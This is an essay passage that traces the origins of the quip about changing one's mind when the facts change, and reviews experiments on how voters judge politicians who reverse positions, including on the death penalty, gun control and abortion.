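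The idea behind the retort is older. Garson O'Toole (2011), who runs Quote Investigator, reported that a member of Parliament, Miss Colman, told the House of Commons in May 1946 that she had changed her view because the facts had changed. She called people who could not do this extremely rigid. O'Toole (2023) later reported that the economist Neil Smith had found a partial match by Keynes himself, in a 1924 article on insurance companies. Keynes warned that an investor who refuses to change his opinion "merely because facts and circumstances have changed" will lose money in the long run. So Keynes did express the idea, but as investment advice and without the retort's closing question.

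People began crediting Churchill with the remark much later. The earliest example in Quote Investigator is from a Florida newspaper in 1999. According to the International Churchill Society (2011), the American politician Mitt Romney credited Churchill while defending himself against a charge of flip-flopping, and a journalist corrected him by crediting Keynes.

The versions also differ in what they defend.

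| Version | Earliest example in Quote Investigator | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| "When events change" | Samuelson, 1970 | The world |
| "When my information changes" | Samuelson, crediting Keynes, 1978 | What the speaker knows |
| "When I'm wrong" | *The Wall Street Journal*, 1983 | The speaker's view of an earlier mistake |
| "When someone persuades me that I am wrong" | An article about the economist Joan Robinson, 1986 | Possibly a principle |

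Robinson knew Keynes well. The version she liked to tell is the only one that would clearly apply to a man whose friends had convinced him that retribution is wrong.

The economist John Kay calls changing one's mind when the facts change a rather minimal standard of intellectual honesty, but it is hard to tell whether someone has met that standard. Samuelson didn't tell the interviewer which events had lowered the inflation rate he would tolerate from 5% to 2%. How much inflation a person will tolerate depends on how much harm they think it does and on how much unemployment they would accept to reduce it. Samuelson might have learned that inflation was more harmful than he had thought, or he might have come to care less about unemployment. The three numbers he published are consistent with either explanation.

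## Do other people accept that only the facts changed?

The news agency that called Samuelson indecisive reacted much as people do in experiments. When participants learn only that someone has changed position, they usually think less of that person. Citing new information can restore their respect, but it helps much less once somebody else suggests a selfish motive. Leaders who first called the issue a moral one find it especially hard to regain respect.

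In 1979, A. R. Allgeier and colleagues showed psychology students a stranger's answers to the same survey on two occasions. Half the students saw that some answers had changed. As Fritz recounts, these students rated the stranger as weaker, more indecisive and less reliable than the others did, and thought the stranger would make a worse leader. The researchers called this "the waffle phenomenon".

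The stranger gave no reason for changing, so the students couldn't tell whether the stranger had learned something or had answered carelessly. Vaisey and Kiley found that most changes in survey answers don't last, so it was reasonable for the students to guess that the stranger was unreliable.

David Doherty, Conor Dowling and Michael Miller ran a similar study with a fictional state representative named Jones in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (2016). Participants thought less of Jones's character if he had changed his position on abortion, and again they weren't told why he had. They minded a change less if it had happened long ago. They were harsher about changes on issues they felt competent to judge, and they felt most competent on abortion. That makes sense, because someone who thinks an issue is simple will find it hard to imagine what Jones could have learned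 about it.

### Practical issues and issues of principle

Margit Tavits (2007) looked for the same reaction in real elections, using 40 years of data from 23 democracies. According to Overcoming Bias' *Hobgoblins of Voter Minds*, she found that parties tended to gain votes after changing their economic positions and lose votes after changing their social ones. They lost votes on social issues even when they moved in the same direction as public opinion. Tavits called the economic issues pragmatic and the social issues principled. She thought voters see a shift on the economy as a response to circumstances, but a shift on a principled issue as "a sign of inconsistency and lack of credibility".

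Her principled issues include environmental protection, the welfare state, and law and order, and people disagree about plenty of facts on all of them. A party that turned against the death penalty for the woman's reason would still count as having shifted on a principled issue. Overcoming Bias concludes that if voters read such shifts as a lack of principle, it will be hard for better information to produce better policy.

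Tavits inferred what voters were thinking from how parties did in elections. In *Policy Shifts and Endogenous Valence of Political Parties*, Jeon tested Tavits's explanation on individual voters, using two British panels that covered 1992 to 2001. The voters had placed themselves and the parties on the same scales at successive elections, so Jeon could separate their reaction to a shift from their reaction to how far away the party ended up. After allowing for that distance, she found no robust evidence that voters punished or rewarded parties for shifting. Nor did voters consistently treat any of the five issues she studied as principled or pragmatic. But four of the issues were economic, such as taxation and unemployment, and the fifth was European integration. The results are therefore little evidence about crime or abortion, where Tavits would expect the heaviest punishment.

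### Leaders who change their minds about justice

Someone can support the death penalty for practical or moral reasons. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) compared leaders who gave different kinds of reasons for the same stance, rather than comparing different issues. Its 15 studies had 5,552 participants in total.

*Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one of these studies, in which nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a stance on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some participants read that the politician's reason was practical, such as avoiding the cost of changing government systems, and others read that it was moral. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had switched sides and why, and then rated the politician again. Other studies in the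 series used different leaders and issues, such as a manager choosing whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system.

In the moral version of the death penalty story, which Fritz quotes, the politician first supports executions as "a matter of justice", because people who have committed an unforgivable wrong should get what they deserve. Later the politician opposes executions, still on grounds of justice, saying that "we can never be 100% certain that the convicted party is guilty" and that defending justice means never risking an innocent person's death.

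People still considered the politician hypocritical despite this appeal to the same value. The table compares leaders who first took a moral stance with leaders who first took a practical one, after both had reversed their positions.

| Judgement of leaders who began with a moral stance | Studies | In the expected direction | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 | 15 | 11 |
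| Less effective | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Less worthy of support | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The result for hypocrisy is the firmest. All 15 studies pointed the expected way, which would happen only about once in 33,000 tries if the kind of stance made no difference. The effect was modest, though. According to Fradera, people rated the leader lower on effectiveness and support because they thought the leader hypocritical.

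Participants who disliked the leader's new position were the most critical, but even those who fully agreed with it saw hypocrisy. Kreps and colleagues had thought people might instead admire the leader's courage, but found almost no sign of this. There was some evidence that participants saw more courage in leaders who cited a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, or who blamed outside circumstances. However, they thought these leaders were just as hypocritical as the others.

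These results look bad for anyone who says "same principles, new facts". But it isn't clear that the politician in the death penalty story can say that. Courts have always made mistakes, and a member of Congress presumably knew this while supporting executions. The politician mentions no new exoneration and no study of wrongful convictions.

The new standard is also stricter than the old one seems to have been. The man who thinks murderers deserve to die could turn against executions after several exonerations while still weighing the same considerations as before, but this politician now refuses to accept any risk of executing an innocent person. A participant could reasonably conclude that by "justice" the politician used to mean punishing the guilty and now means protecting the innocent.

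Participants may also have had an objection that no explanation could resolve. Adams reports in *U professor's study illustrates risks for a leader who changes mind* that the researchers concluded people see sticking to a moral view as an obligation. If so, participants may believe that the leader sincerely changed and still object, much as someone might object to a broken promise even when there is a good excuse. The woman would be in a better position if she had said from the start that she supported executions only because they save lives. Her commitment would then have been to saving lives, and she would still be keeping it.

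### When an explanation helps

Other researchers have found that politicians can avoid much of the disapproval for a reversal by explaining it. In a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, a fictional president threatened to enter a foreign conflict and then backed down. Participants thought less of this president than of one who had been consistent, unless the president said that new information had changed the decision.

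Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, tested the same kind of explanation on a drier subject, a patent bill. The 1,078 participants read about a member of the House of Representatives, and most also read that somebody had accused the member of flip-flopping on the bill. Some then read that a fact-checking organization had cleared the member, and others read that it had confirmed the charge. Some of this second group also read an explanation from the member. In one version, the member said that simple fairness was at stake and that voting the other way would have betrayed a core belief. In the other, the member said that it is important not to ignore new information, and that a change had become necessary "as more details emerged about the bill".

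The table compares each group's ratings with those of people who read nothing about the patent bill.

| What participants read | Difference in rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Accused of flip-flopping, then cleared | −0.28 |
| Changed position, no explanation | −0.40 |
| Changed position because of a core belief | −0.15 |
| Changed position because of new information | −0.04 |

New information removed nearly all of the harm. Whether it worked better than the appeal to a core belief is less clear, because the difference between the two groups is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. Even a false accusation did more harm than a true one that came with a good explanation.

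The member never said what the new information was, and participants never learned which side of the bill the member had been on. They couldn't check whether the information justified the change, so they were responding only to the kind of explanation the member gave.

In another experiment, with 1,550 participants, Robison used a candidate who had switched sides on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. The switch lowered the candidate's rating by 0.30 standard deviations without an explanation and by 0.15 with an appeal to fairness. With an explanation that weighed more college places for immigrants' children against more strain on government services, the rating fell by 0.26. This explanation was more factual, but it contained no new facts either. It also gave an argument for each side, so people could pick the one they already liked and hold it against the candidate.

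Participants who heard an explanation considered political motives, such as winning votes, at least as important as participants who heard none did, and those who read about the bill's effects considered them more important. So people can think better of a politician for explaining a reversal and still suspect other motives.

Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and Robert Van Houweling (2015) also found that explanations help, but their evidence is less direct, because accepting an explanation for an unwelcome vote doesn't require a constituent to forgive a broken commitment. They studied how legislators explain their positions to constituents, including positions the constituents dislike. Robison counts this as work on explanations in general, not reversals.

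### Why the studies seem to disagree

Kreps and colleagues concluded that moral leaders can do little to avoid seeming hypocritical when they change their minds, while Robison found that a sentence or two of explanation can repair a politician's reputation. These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. In Kreps and colleagues' study of nearly 800 people, every politician gave a reason for switching, and the researchers compared those who had begun with a moral stance with those who had begun with a practical one. Robison compared politicians who explained themselves with politicians who didn't. An explanation could therefore help a moral leader a good deal, yet that leader could still seem more hypocritical than a practical one.

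They also asked about different things. Robison combined a general rating with ratings of traits such as intelligence and open-mindedness. A voter can think a politician is intelligent and open-minded but also somewhat hypocritical.

The circumstances differed too. Few people have strong moral feelings about patents, and the member of Congress had not taken a moral stance on them. Fritz points out that Levendusky and Horowitz made clear to participants that backing down was the right decision, which would limit criticism of almost anyone who backed down.

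The most useful experiment for the woman's case would combine features of these studies. Participants would read about a leader who supported the death penalty as a way to save innocent lives and later opposed it. They would be randomly assigned to read that the leader had seen new research on deterrence, had come to think killing was wrong in itself, or had given no reason. They would then rate how hypocritical the leader was. None of the experiments described here does all of this.

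### New information and a charge of opportunism

A more recent study, Robison's *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (2021), comes closer by using a real reversal on a subject people care about. Kirsten Gillibrand had a perfect rating from the National Rifle Association when she was in the House. After her appointment to the Senate in 2009, she began to support gun control, and within about a year the association gave her an F. She explained that she had learned about the consequences of gun violence, partly by meeting victims' families.

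Among both Democrats and Republicans, participants who read this explanation rated her more highly than those who read only about the reversal. When the explanation appeared with a columnist's charge that she had acted out of political opportunism, ratings were clearly lower than with the explanation alone, and about the same as with no explanation. It made no clear difference whether the columnist was liberal or conservative.

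Meeting bereaved families can teach a senator facts about gun violence, but it can also make facts she already knew matter more to her, as meeting the man from death row did for the woman in the earlier example. The woman would want to keep these two effects apart, but Gillibrand's explanation combines them. Participants who believed Gillibrand may therefore have accepted that she had changed sincerely without accepting that only her view of the facts had changed.

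The same participants read about Senator Bob Corker, who had opposed the Republican tax cuts and then voted for them. He cited conversations with business leaders and the possibility that the cuts would bring foreign investment to Tennessee. His reason was more purely factual than Gillibrand's, but on average it didn't help him, because Republicans and Democrats reacted in opposite ways. Robison suggests that the bill's connection to Donald Trump may explain the opposite reactions. When participants also read that Corker stood to profit personally from the bill, they rated him lower than if he had offered no defense.

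People may judge a change of mind more generously when they can tell that the evidence was real. Lande-Brenner and Mayo (2025), in *Changing Minds, Gaining Trust*, found that people placed more trust in someone who changed a view in response to contrary information than in someone who kept the original view, especially when the information was objective. Allgeier and colleagues found the opposite, and the most obvious explanation is that their students had seen only the changed answers. Lande-Brenner and Mayo presented their work as a conference poster, so it needs confirmation. It also concerns attitude change in general, not politicians seeking election.

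Observers also differ in how they judge people who change their minds. Nautilus' *The Case for More Intellectual Humility* describes research by Mark Leary and colleagues in which people who readily admitted they might be wrong were less inclined to call politicians flip-floppers. These people were not simply gullible, since they were also better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

### What a short description leaves out

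Fritz doubts that these experiments show how people judge real leaders. Participants who read two short statements can't see or hear the leader, or draw on years of watching them. They usually don't know whether the leader stood to gain from the change, or has changed position on many other issues. Fritz thinks people rely on all of this in everyday life, and that without it a cynical participant will assume the worst.

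Fritz is right that the missing details matter, but adding them could make the judgements harsher. When Robison added one such detail, a possible selfish motive, ratings fell. Fritz expects this effect too, and suggests testing the opposite case, in which the leader stands to lose something important by changing.

Faces and voices may not help much either. Fritz acknowledges that people in studies correctly tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Fritz replies that these studies restrict people to a single moment, whereas constituents can observe a leader for years. That is a good reason to trust a long record, but it gives little reason to trust people's impressions of a televised announcement. Fritz suggests that Barack Obama seemed brave when he changed his mind about same-sex marriage, and Hillary Clinton hypocritical when she did the same, because people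 found Obama more authentic. If so, people may have read the two politicians' motives accurately, or they may have just preferred Obama's manner.

### Are the observers right?

Jones and the anonymous member of the House are fictional, so nobody can be right or wrong about why they changed their minds. Gillibrand had real motives, but we can't tell from the ratings what they were. A politician who lied about learning new information could have given the same explanation and been forgiven just as much.

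Such an explanation is weaker evidence of sincerity if an insincere person could easily give it too. Suppose that 100 politicians reverse themselves, 30 because of new evidence and 70 to win votes. If all of them say "new information came to light", a listener who believes them will be right only 30% of the time. Suppose instead that all 30 sincere politicians can point to a particular study that bears on their old reason, but only 10 of the other 70 can find one. Of the 40 politicians who point to a study, 30 are then sincere, or 75%. Participants who restored the member of Congress to favor for mentioning unspecified details were generous, since an insincere politician could easily have said the same thing.

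Having good reason to doubt why someone changed position doesn't show that the facts they cite are false. In March 2019, when Joe Biden was preparing to run for president, his campaign said that he supported the Hyde Amendment, which bars federal money for nearly all abortions. It said so again in early June, but later that week he announced that he opposed the amendment. He said that politics had nothing to do with the change, and that Republican attacks on Planned Parenthood had left women with unequal access to abortion. According to Fritz, few people believed him, since he was seeking the Democratic nomination and had switched within days. The timing and the political advantage are good reasons to doubt his motive, but they aren't evidence about access to abortion. What he said about access could have been true even if it wasn't why he switched.

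Calling a person hypocritical is also a stronger claim than saying she changed her principles. London Business School's *When leaders change their minds* describes work by Effron and colleagues, who treat hypocrisy as an observer's interpretation of why someone's words and deeds don't match. Fritz looks to the person's own beliefs and motives, so observers can be wrong. Fritz discusses a case almost exactly like the woman's, in which the person who reverses has kept the same moral values and isn't a hypocrite, even if many people say otherwise.

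Fritz adds that someone who sincerely gives up a moral belief for a better one isn't a hypocrite either. A white supremacist who comes to see other people as equals has changed a principle and improved. So if the woman had come to reject retribution without noticing, her critics would be right to deny that only the facts had changed, but she wouldn't be a hypocrite. She would be one if she still privately favored executions and opposed them in public because her voters did.
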